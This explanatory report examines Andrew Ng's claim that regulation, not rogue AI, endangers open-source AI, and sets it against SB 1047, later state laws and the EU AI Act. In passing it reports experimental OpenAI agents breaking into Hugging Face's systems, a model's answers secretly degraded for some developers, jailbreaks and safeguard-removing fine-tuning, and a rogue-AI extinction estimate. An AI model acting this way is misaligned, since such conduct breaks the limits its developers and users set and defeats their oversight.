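# Andrew Ng's warning that regulation, not rogue AI, is the real threat to open-source AI

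## What did Andrew Ng claim, and how does his argument work?

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist and educator who has argued since 2023 that badly designed laws endanger open-source artificial intelligence and that fears of AI escaping human control are overblown. He has made this argument against the European Union's AI Act, California's bill SB 1047 and, in 2026, US export controls on AI models. The statement that regulation, not rogue AI, is the real threat to open-source AI is a summary of his position, not a quotation. A rogue AI is a system that pursues a goal its developers neither intended nor permit, whether or not anyone means harm.

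Ng co-founded Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Gardels writes in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both once worked for Ng. Ng also co-founded the online-education company Coursera and teaches at Stanford University. He leads AI Fund, a firm that backs companies building AI products, which gives him a commercial interest in cheap, freely available models.

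Many of Ng's statements on regulation come from letters signed "Andrew" in The Batch, the weekly newsletter of his teaching company, DeepLearning.AI. He writes them for people who build AI, and they are closer to campaigning than to scholarship. At least once, he asked readers to speak out against a bill.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learns from its data, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. With a closed model, users can only send a prompt to the company and see the reply. Ng showed the difference to the Financial Times in 2024 by switching off his laptop's WiFi and running a model from the French company Mistral off the hard disk, according to an account reproduced by OODA Loop. He usually calls such models "open source". Strictly, that term also requires an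 open licence and often the code and training data, which the makers of open-weight models do not necessarily publish, as BetaKit noted in *The new AI battle line is drawn* (2026).

### His nearest wordings

Earlier in 2023, Ng wrote on Twitter that he saw no "meaningful risk" of human extinction from AI, a post Fox Business covered in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. That autumn, he combined this view with a warning about regulation in his Halloween letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. He wrote that AI could help people lead longer and healthier lives, and that one of the few things that could stop it was "regulators passing ill-advised laws that impede progress". He had sought out people who worried about extinction and found their arguments "frustratingly vague". He thought they amounted to saying that it could happen,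 which nobody can disprove.

Two weeks later he took the message to political and business leaders in San Francisco. He wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that governments should neither outlaw open-source software nor pass rules that stifle its development. On 15 November, at a panel that the World Economic Forum published as *State of Generative AI* (2023), he said his biggest surprise of the year was the time he was spending persuading governments "not to outlaw open-source software". The quotation comes from a machine-generated transcript.

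Ng's claim is strongest when he uses the word "outlaw", but in these statements he cited no bill that would have banned open models outright. On the panel he also made a weaker claim, about laws that leave open release legal but make it impractical for many organisations. All his examples fit this weaker claim: licences, reporting duties and, from 2024, liability.

### The argument

Ng starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It has too many uses to list, and nobody has thought of most of them yet. On the panel he described software that sends a customer's email to the right department. He and a very good team once took about six months to build it. With a large model as a building block, he said, hundreds of thousands of people could do it in perhaps a week. Anything that slows work on the underlying models slows all such uses at once, and Ng believes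 the good uses far outnumber the bad. He bases this on the history of electricity, the internet and the combustion engine, and offers no measurement.

Ng then turns to what a law should regulate. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which Constantin (2026) dates to December 2023 in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, compares an AI model to Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor. The motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car that contains it is an application. Regulators can work out what makes a blender safe, but they cannot do so by examining the motor, because the same motor could go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng added the dialysis machine and the bomb in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a 2024 letter against SB 1047, where he credited the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the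 general principle that safety is a property of applications, not models.

Ng also used the motor comparison to argue against compute thresholds, which are legal cut-offs based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as the one in a 2023 White House executive order. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either could run machinery in a laboratory that makes a bioweapon, and a small model can give bad medical advice as readily as a large one. He proposed measuring reach instead, arguing that a chatbot with 100 million users poses more risk than a research project with 100, and that the company behind it can afford to comply with complicated rules.

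Ng attributes the appeal of model-level rules partly to incentives. He accepts that many people who fear extinction are sincere, but he wrote that others gain speaking fees, donations or campaign contributions from the fear, and that some large companies would rather not compete with free models. All this gives lobbyists and legislators cover for rules that would otherwise look like protection for incumbents. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter that seems to date from 2024 and that a blog reposted in December 2025, he added vanity and salesmanship as motives, since saying a technology could destroy the world implies that it is worth a lot of money. These motives don't show whether the danger is real, because people can profit from a true warning too. Ng needs separate reasons to doubt the danger, and he gives some in his Senate statement.

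The last step in the argument is why these rules would hurt open models in particular. Under licensing, a developer must get government permission before training or releasing a model, and Ng expected that to impede open development. *Blenders Versus Bombs* gives the clearest version of the liability argument. If the law held a motor manufacturer responsible for every harmful use of its motors, the manufacturer would close or make motors too small to be useful. Such a law would be hardest on open developers because strangers can alter their models after release. There is also a financial reason, which Ng leaves implicit. A group that gives its model away earns no fees from users to pay for auditors, lawyers or damages. This reason fits a university laboratory or a small start-up well, but it fits Meta, which released the open Llama models, poorly.

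### Rules that Ng supports

Ng does not oppose all AI law. On the day of his Halloween letter SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as favouring "thoughtful regulation", and even in his complaint about the EU AI Act he praised its treatment of software that sorts job applications or predicts crime. At various times he has asked for:

- safety rules for medical devices and self-driving cars, and fairness rules for software that decides who gets a loan
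- transparency and auditing for services with very large audiences, including a wider version of PATA, a proposed US law on access to social-media companies' data
- more money for the US standards agency NIST and the Department of Energy, with a mandate to write out AI catastrophe scenarios and estimate the odds of each
- bans on whole classes of application where necessary, such as certain munitions
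- strict laws against fake intimate images that people make with AI without the subject's consent.

The last item comes from an October 2026 interview with The Economist, which the Russian state outlet RT en Español reported in *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026).

### Agreement with Yann LeCun

Ng wrote in November 2023 that he and Yann LeCun both distinguished technology from applications. LeCun, a professor at New York University, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. That September he had told a Senate committee that he favoured the free exchange of "open source code, and trained models", as NYU reported in *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. In a 2023 post preserved in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to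 their own advantage. If the fear campaigns succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI".

Ng talks mostly about useful products that nobody will build, while LeCun talks about power. LeCun feared that regulation of open models would leave AI platforms to a handful of American and Chinese companies, damaging democracy and cultural diversity, as The Decoder reported in *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. His employer, Meta, stood to gain from open models, which made his motives as easy to question as those of the companies he accused. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded his own company, AMI Labs, according to TechCentral.ie. His view had not softened by the VivaTech conference in 2026, where he said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", as French Tech Journal reported in *LLM-pilled*.

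### Danger to open models or danger to people

Ng's warning can be read in two ways. The narrower reading is about what might stop people from publishing and using open models. A law is the obvious threat, because a government can forbid publication or make it expensive. A rogue AI could hardly stop people from publishing or using the models except by frightening a government into passing such a law.

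Ng also makes a broader claim, that over-regulation will hurt people more than AI will. In a March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he compared AI to nuclear power. He argued that exaggerated fear held back nuclear plants, and that air pollution from other energy sources then caused millions of premature deaths.

Either claim could be true without the other. A law might end open release and still be worth having if open models were dangerous enough, or it might leave open models alone and do harm elsewhere. Legal texts and developers' behaviour can provide evidence for or against the narrower claim, that regulation threatens open models. Testing the wider claim, that regulation does more harm than good, requires comparing the benefits lost with the harms avoided. For that comparison, Ng offers analogies and a rough calculation.

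### When the danger is in the model

The motor comparison works best where a model does little until somebody builds it into a product. Critics deny that this is true of the most capable models. One speaker in the Canadian parliamentary record on openparliament.ca argued that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model". The speaker said that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so a regulator who addresses them one at a time will always be behind. The same speaker also wanted rules for applications and saw no conflict between the two levels. At most, Ng's distinction shows that rules for models are a poor substitute for rules on products, not that the two conflict.

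The objection is stronger for models with open weights. Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, was on the November 2023 panel with Ng and was preparing to release a multilingual model herself. She said that released weights are a file anyone can copy, and that after that "we lose our ability to track where it's being used". She thought open source was critical to research but also amplified risk. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model after release, while the developer of an open model can act only before release.

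In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng concedes that there is "no known defense" against fine-tuning that undoes an open model's training to refuse harmful requests. He takes this as proof that no developer could meet a duty to prevent misuse. A supporter of regulation can take it as a reason to test a model before anyone publishes the weights. Both inferences are sound, and the choice between them depends on how much damage the worst uses could do.

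Ng replies that safeguards on closed models fail too. Users regularly find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and Ng pointed to research from Anthropic on one that is hard to defend against. He also holds that openness helps defenders, because more people can look for flaws. When the moderator put Hooker's point to him, he answered that transparency reduces risk and cited his fellow panellist Peter Hallinan of Amazon Web Services. Hallinan's own answer was "It's both". Ng's reply doesn't change the fact that a company can repair a closed model after somebody finds a jailbreak but cannot repair the copies of an open model on other people's computers. In 2026 Ng presented this permanence as an attraction, telling film-makers in Los Angeles that nations want open weights because nobody can take them away, Gardels reported.

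Ng weakens his horsepower argument by admitting that people can build more dangerous things with bigger motors. If the same is true of models, a compute threshold is a crude measure of the worst a model could do. The useful question is then how crude it is, and the fact that small models can also cause harm does not answer that.

### The Senate estimate

In his Senate statement, Ng tried to estimate the probability that rogue AI would cause human extinction within 100 years. He listed three steps that such a catastrophe would require, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the probabilities.

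| Step | Ng's figure | If the leading systems share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A top AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Other leading systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it | 1% | close to 100% |
| The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone | 1% | 1% |
| All three | 1 in 10,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Ng multiplied 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 to get one in ten million per century, which implies an expected wait of about a billion years. He gave a reason for each figure, arguing that today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law, that many groups are learning to detect dangerous AI, and that safeguards surround the weapons that could make the Earth uninhabitable. He also called the calculation a hypothetical illustration of a method, with "debatable assumptions", and asked for more rigorous study. Constantin repeated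 the figure in 2026 without that caveat.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given. The second row should therefore give the chance that the other leading systems fail *once one of them has gone rogue*. Developers train leading models by similar methods on overlapping data, so a flaw that corrupts one system may well be present in the rest. If they all share the flaw and none raises the alarm, the second factor approaches 1, and the result rises a hundredfold to 0.001 × 1 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The third factor might rise too, since a rogue system that nobody opposes has a better chance of getting hold of weapons. If that factor were 10% instead of 1%, the total would be one in 10,000.

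These numbers are still small, and independence alone does not refute Ng's view that the risk is tiny. The first factor matters more, and he had little evidence about it in either direction. The estimate also covers only one route to one outcome, so it leaves out a rogue system that broke into computers or caused a lesser disaster.

Ng discussed two other dangers without giving numbers. He argued that making a bioweapon would stay hard even with a chatbot's instructions, because the difficulty is in the laboratory work. He compared this to winning an Olympic medal, which is still hard even though a chatbot can tell anyone how to do it. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be producing cheap new cures before a poorly equipped terrorist could make a pathogen. On hacking, he thought that making software flaws easier to find would favour defenders, who can patch them.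 He allowed one exception, where an attacker has far better AI than its victim, such as a hostile state attacking a regional bank.

### His position in 2026

Ng's tone hardened in the March 2026 letter on "anti-AI propaganda". He wrote that warnings that AI could cause human extinction had largely failed with the public, citing a British group's study that tested alarming messages about AI. Opponents, he wrote, were moving on to warfare, the environment, jobs and children. He said that each of these deserved serious attention and that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, but he objected to organisations that pick whichever worry polls best. In the same letter he backed a White House proposal for preemption, under which federal law would override state laws that limit AI development.

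In June, Ng made a further concession in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*. Anthropic's model Mythos had become markedly better at finding vulnerabilities in code without human help, and Ng wrote that attackers might exploit flaws before defenders could find and patch them, which he called "a legitimate risk". The White House responded to Mythos with an executive order that stepped up defensive work and set up a framework for leading laboratories to share their models with the government voluntarily. Ng considered the order a close call and a "reasonable compromise".

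This was less of a reversal than it might seem, since the regional bank he described in 2023 faced the same threat. But it strains his distinction between technology and applications, because the danger he acknowledged came from a model's general skill at finding flaws, before anyone had built a product with it, and the remedy he approved involved handing over the model. He still opposed compulsion. He noted that many US states require hundreds of hours of training before a person may braid hair for money, and he would rather have no rule than that one. The worst outcome in his example is lice or an infection, so it does not help much in a case where the severity of the worst outcome is in dispute.

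Later that month, in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng wrote about access to Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. He thought its limits on hacking and bioweapons were "well justified", but he objected to Anthropic also keeping developers from using the model to build competing ones, at first by secretly weakening its answers. The US government then required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Ng opposed these export controls, which the government later lifted. The episode gave him a new argument for open weights, which is that a company or a government can withdraw a closed model from people who depend on it.

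Ng's concession about hacking did not extend to warnings of human extinction. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that those warnings were "much more science fiction than science", Constantin reported. In the October interview with The Economist, he was asked about a group of experimental OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to RT en Español, he described the breach as an engineering problem for developers to fix and said that AI would become safer as they found faults, as commercial aviation had. Aviation is an awkward comparison for him, because US regulators certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft that carry them.

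## What did SB 1047 and later state bills require of open models?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because it never took effect, Ng's charges can be checked only against its wording, which kept changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions. Ng published the letter *Blenders Versus Bombs* on 5 June, the day an amended draft appeared, and wrote *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* in July, when the 3 July draft was current. The changes that most helped open developers came in August, after both letters.

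### Who had to comply, and with what

The bill's duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined this as a model whose training took both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Legislature added the cost condition in its draft of 5 June. Until then, the bill had applied to any model above 10^26 operations, and to any model likely to perform as well as one of that size.

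A person who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

These thresholds were high for 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put 10^26 operations at roughly ten times the compute used to train any existing model. By that estimate, the bill would not have applied to any open model then available, though it would have applied to larger successors.

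Under the final bill, the developer of a covered model had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training, follow it, and publish a redacted copy
- be able to shut the model down
- test before release whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

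Under SB 1047, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also qualified. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute ($10 million if the compute cost $100 million), and up to 30% for later violations.

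The drafts differed on most of the points that Ng attacked:

| Point | 5 June draft | 3 July draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable assurance" | "reasonable care" |
| Annual compliance paper | certificate under penalty of perjury | certificate under penalty of perjury | signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Overseer | Frontier Model Division | the Division, under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
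| When a fine-tuned model stops being a derivative of the original | above 25% of the original training compute | at 3 × 10^25 operations | at 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| What a shutdown must reach | copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exception for standard licences | any covered model, plus derivatives the developer controls | only models and derivatives the developer controls |

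### Liability and perjury

Ng argued in June that developers might be liable for other people's misuse, and he repeated the argument in 2025, using a hammer as his analogy instead of an electric motor. But the drafts let the state sue a developer for breaking a duty, and did not make damage by a user a violation in itself.

The duties in the June draft were severe, though. A developer had to give reasonable assurance that a model had no "hazardous capability", including one that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. An open developer would have had to consider every modification a skilled stranger might make. Later that month the legislature replaced this term with a test of whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August it adopted "reasonable care", the familiar standard of negligence law, and limited the bill to harm that a model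 "materially" enabled. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Ng's hammer comparison describes the final bill poorly, because the bill's duties concerned catastrophic risks and left out most everyday misuse. But the bill did require developers to guard against what other people might do with a model, so that part of Ng's complaint still applied after the amendments.

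Ng was right about perjury when he wrote his July letter. The California Legislature's July draft required the chief technology officer or a more senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and to describe in the certificate the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause. Ng asked how a team could swear to this when leading researchers were unsure themselves, and he warned of fines and jail. But perjury law punishes lying, not honest mistakes, as he half conceded by suggesting that a developer could rely on expert advice to show there was no intent to lie. The requirement also applied only to companies with covered models, not to ordinary open-source contributors. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, so this objection no longer applied.

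### The Frontier Model Division and small teams

The July draft would have created a Frontier Model Division inside a state agency. Ng complained that this "unelected" body could charge fees, dictate standards and "arbitrarily" change how much fine-tuning brought a team under its oversight. The Division could have changed that threshold starting in 2027, and the draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. But "arbitrarily" was an exaggeration, because the Division had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards and focus on the models with the greatest risk. Its fees could not exceed its reasonable costs, and developers had to "consider" its guidance.

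The legislature abolished the Division in August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributed the August changes to talks with industry, academics and open-source groups; he worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Unelected officials kept some of the power that worried Ng. The Government Operations Agency could still change both compute thresholds, though not the dollar amounts, if a board of appointees approved. It could also now write binding rules for audits. The open-source community kept one seat on the board, but the board grew from five seats to nine, and the community lost an advisory committee that would have looked at tax credits for smaller open models.

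For small teams, the dollar amounts mattered most. Suppose a team has $50,000 to fine-tune an open model that is large enough to be a covered model. If $100 million buys about 10^26 operations, as the bill's main thresholds imply, then $50,000 buys about 5 × 10^22. The team would need 600 times as much compute to reach the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25. Even under the July draft, it would not have counted as a developer, so it would have owed the state no certificate, audit or safety plan. The Division could have lowered the threshold from 2027, but it would have had to cut it by a factor of 600 to reach this team. Under the final bill, the team would also have had to spend more than $10 million, or 200 times its budget, to count as a developer.

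Ng warned that small teams might have to hire auditors. In July this was therefore very unlikely, and the final bill ruled it out for any team with a budget like this one.

Ng had a better case when he called the bill hard to follow. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the $50,000 model is neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This looks like a drafting slip, since the July version of the clause had no dollar figure. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, described the clause as requiring *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations, although the text made that number a maximum. The wording would not have put any duty on the small team, but it left unclear how far the original developer was responsible for cheap modifications.

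### Shutdown, and safeguards that others can remove

Developers cannot switch off a model on someone else's laptop, so a duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on open weights. SB 1047 came close to imposing such a duty before June, because its wording covered copies in the possession of any "person". The June draft limited the duty to machines held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, and exempted models received under a standard licence, as open models are.

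Later that month the Assembly committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The July text did not fully support that assurance. It limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. In August the legislature extended the limit to covered models, so an open developer could comply by being able to stop training and switch off its own copies.

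The duty to prevent harm was a harder problem for open developers. In his July letter, Ng quoted a requirement to protect "the covered model and all covered model derivatives" against unsafe modification, but replaced the next words, "controlled by the developer", with an ellipsis. Those words made this duty much lighter for an open developer. But even in the final bill, other duties had no such limit. A developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause a critical harm, whether or not it controlled them, and could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause one.

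Some of the best evidence for Ng's side came from the Assembly committee's analysis. The committee cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, for the training of GPT-4. It compared this with OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth as much data. Yet under the bill, the original developer remained responsible until somebody had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the compute that defined a covered model. The committee considered whether developers could guarantee safety across such a range and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

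The committee's remedy was to let the Division adjust the threshold, but lowering it would have moved responsibility from the original developer to smaller and smaller teams. The $10 million floor protected those teams and left more of the responsibility with the company that published the weights.

That company also faced uncertainty about what a court would accept. A court judging "reasonable care" could compare its safety protocol with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models. If most of those companies kept their weights private, they would have controls after release that an open developer lacks. Ng feared that a jury would apply the standard with hindsight, years after the release. A cautious company might have kept its weights private to avoid that risk, leaving the small team with no model to fine-tune.

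Supporters could answer that reasonable care does not require a guarantee of safety. A developer can remove the safeguards itself, fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks and see how much it helps. If the modified model is little help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, the developer has good evidence that releasing the weights is reasonable. The rule is meant to stop the release if the model helps a great deal.

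Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was among the bill's leading defenders. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. They wrote on 7 August, when the July draft was current, so they were defending a stricter bill than the one that reached Newsom.

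Bengio and his colleagues were right that SB 1047 was not a licensing scheme, but it could restrict open models more than closed ones. An open developer could comply if its model would not be dangerous with its safeguards removed. If the model would be dangerous, a closed developer might still release it behind safeguards, while an open developer probably could not release the weights at all. Ng was therefore right that the bill could have stopped some open releases, but only of very large models with evidence of catastrophic capability.

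### Newsom's veto and Ng's account of it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by cost and compute, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions of large systems. He did not mention open source.

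Ng announced Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* with the words "We won!" He wrote that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. He quoted Newsom's complaint that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" and presented the veto as a win for regulation based on evidence.

The quotation is accurate, and Newsom's point about high-risk settings resembles Ng's view that the law should regulate applications. But Ng left out how much Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters. In the same paragraph, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His worry about small models also counts against Ng's conclusion, because a law that addressed it would have to cover more developers,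 including many that publish open weights and could never spend $100 million on training.

### State laws after the veto

Ng returned to state laws in July 2025 in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, arguing that lobbyists find it easiest to push through anti-competitive rules while a technology is new, and that regulators relax the rules once they understand the technology better. One of his examples was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which had passed the legislature but still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. He wrote that it would put "ambiguous and unreasonable requirements" on model builders and hamper open source.

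Ng had grounds for this criticism. The version the legislature had passed repeated SB 1047's most difficult rule for open developers, a ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to remove the ban and turn the act into a disclosure law. Ng's criticism therefore doesn't fit the law that New York adopted.

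Ng also wrote that the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act had started out with many of SB 1047's problems. But the original bill was closer to Colorado's AI law, which regulates high-risk applications such as hiring and lending rather than models. He accurately described the final law, which focuses on particular harmful uses, puts more of the burden on government agencies than on private companies, and sets up an advisory council and a programme for supervised testing.

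In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. Wiener wrote it after Newsom vetoed the earlier bill and convened a working group on the most advanced models. A California Senate press release described SB 53 as turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. It mainly requires developers that pass a compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that pass only the compute threshold publish a simpler report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a near-final version set no particular standards for these disclosures and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they managed the risks.

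SB 53 suits open developers much better than SB 1047 did. Its revenue test, which SB 1047 lacked, exempts a university or non-profit laboratory from the heaviest duties even if it trains a very large model. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a risky model. Large developers must describe how they secure *unreleased* weights, wording that allows them to publish the weights later. A company like Meta would have to explain how it assessed an open model, but would not have to stop other people from modifying it.

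In the 2025 letter, Ng also lamented the defeat of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republicans in Congress had tried to put into the federal budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Ng conceded that ten years was perhaps "a step too far" and suggested two years, covering only the most problematic proposals. He wanted to give regulators time to learn, and his theory is partly supported by what happened in Texas, New York and California, which all ended up with lighter rules than they had first considered. But they did so without a moratorium, and a blanket two-year pause would have blocked SB 53 along with the bills Ng feared.

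## What did the EU AI Act and US federal measures require of open models?

The European Union's AI Act sets specific, binding rules for open models. The United States has no comparable federal statute and has acted mainly through executive orders and export rules. The bills that would have most restricted open models have not become law.

### The draft Ng was answering

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version that added duties for developers of foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament's record of the procedure. It set Parliament's negotiating position but did not make the Act law. Talks with the member states were still going on in November, when Ng complained of "onerous reporting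 requirements" in *Keep Open Source Free!* He sided with France and Germany, which had just objected to the foundation-model rules.

"Reporting requirements" was a mild description of the draft. KEI's *New EU AI legislation* reproduces its Article 28b, which covered models under "free and open source licences" like any others. A developer had to:

- show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
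- check its training data for unsuitable sources and bias
- design the model for "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life
- write extensive technical documentation and keep it for ten years
- run a quality-management system and register the model in an EU database.

Article 28b had no size threshold, so a small laboratory's foundation model was subject to the same list of requirements as OpenAI's. In Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Paul Keller counted six uses of the word "appropriate" in the article and predicted that all but the largest companies would struggle to comply. In *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act*, Law and Krier (2023) also expected "significant liabilities" for some open developers. Law and Krier were policy researchers at Google DeepMind, whose head LeCun accused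 of seeking regulatory capture, so the criticism also came from outside the open-source camp.

It was less clear whether volunteers had to comply. A recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the law's articles, suggested that posting a free component in an open repository did not count as putting it on the market. Law and Krier read the duties as applying to commercial activity, which included selling technical support for a free model. Keller thought the recital and the article contradicted each other. Ng's complaint was therefore sound for companies, but it was uncertain whether it applied to hobbyists.

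Keller suggested basic duties for every foundation model and further duties for those in wide or commercial use. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a position paper his organisation, Open Future, published that July with Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and others, also asked for rules that balanced safeguards with open development. The final Act has two levels of duties, but a model's level depends mainly on its capability.

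### Exemptions in the final Act

The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It treats AI systems, such as chatbots or hiring tools, separately from the models inside them, much as Ng separates applications from technology.

Article 2(12), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts open-source AI systems unless they count as high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 requires transparency about chatbots and synthetic content. The law firm Orrick called the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). An open-source spam filter would normally qualify. An open-source chatbot must still make clear that it is a machine, and an open-source tool for sorting job applications is subject to the same high-risk requirements as a commercial one. Ng has little reason to object to these rules, because they govern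 applications.

The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" where Parliament had written "foundation model". *Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it, gives developers of these models four main duties: technical documentation for regulators, documentation for companies that build on the model, a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and a public summary of the training data. Open developers are exempt from both kinds of documentation if their licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model and they publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Developers outside the EU who meet these conditions also don't need a representative there.

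Developers of open models must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy that respects publishers' and artists' refusals to have their work mined for data. Recital 104 of the AI Act explains that publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what it was trained on or whether its developer obeyed copyright law. For most open models, then, the remaining duties are unrelated to rogue AI or dangerous misuse.

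The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable models. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models with equivalent capabilities or impact. The developer must then produce all the ordinary documentation. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the developer to test the model against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

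The stated reasons for this level include misuse and rogue AI. Recital 110 of the Act lists help with weapons and hacking, problems of human control, and models that copy themselves. Ng wrote in 2023 that the EU worried more about extinction than US officials did. The recital does not mention extinction, but it shows that fears about control influenced the law.

### A small open model and a frontier model

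Suppose a European start-up trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 7 billion × 5 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10^23. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model which generates language is general-purpose. This model exceeds that threshold but uses only about 1/48 of the computation that marks systemic risk. If the start-up releases it under a true open-source licence, it must still adopt the copyright policy, publish the training-data summary and cooperate with regulators. It does not have to carry out the Act's systemic-risk assessment or report serious incidents under Article 55.

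Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold, so the EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. California's SB 1047 would not have covered it, since the total is less than half of the bill's threshold of 10^26. Meta has until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025. A new model of that size has no such grace period.

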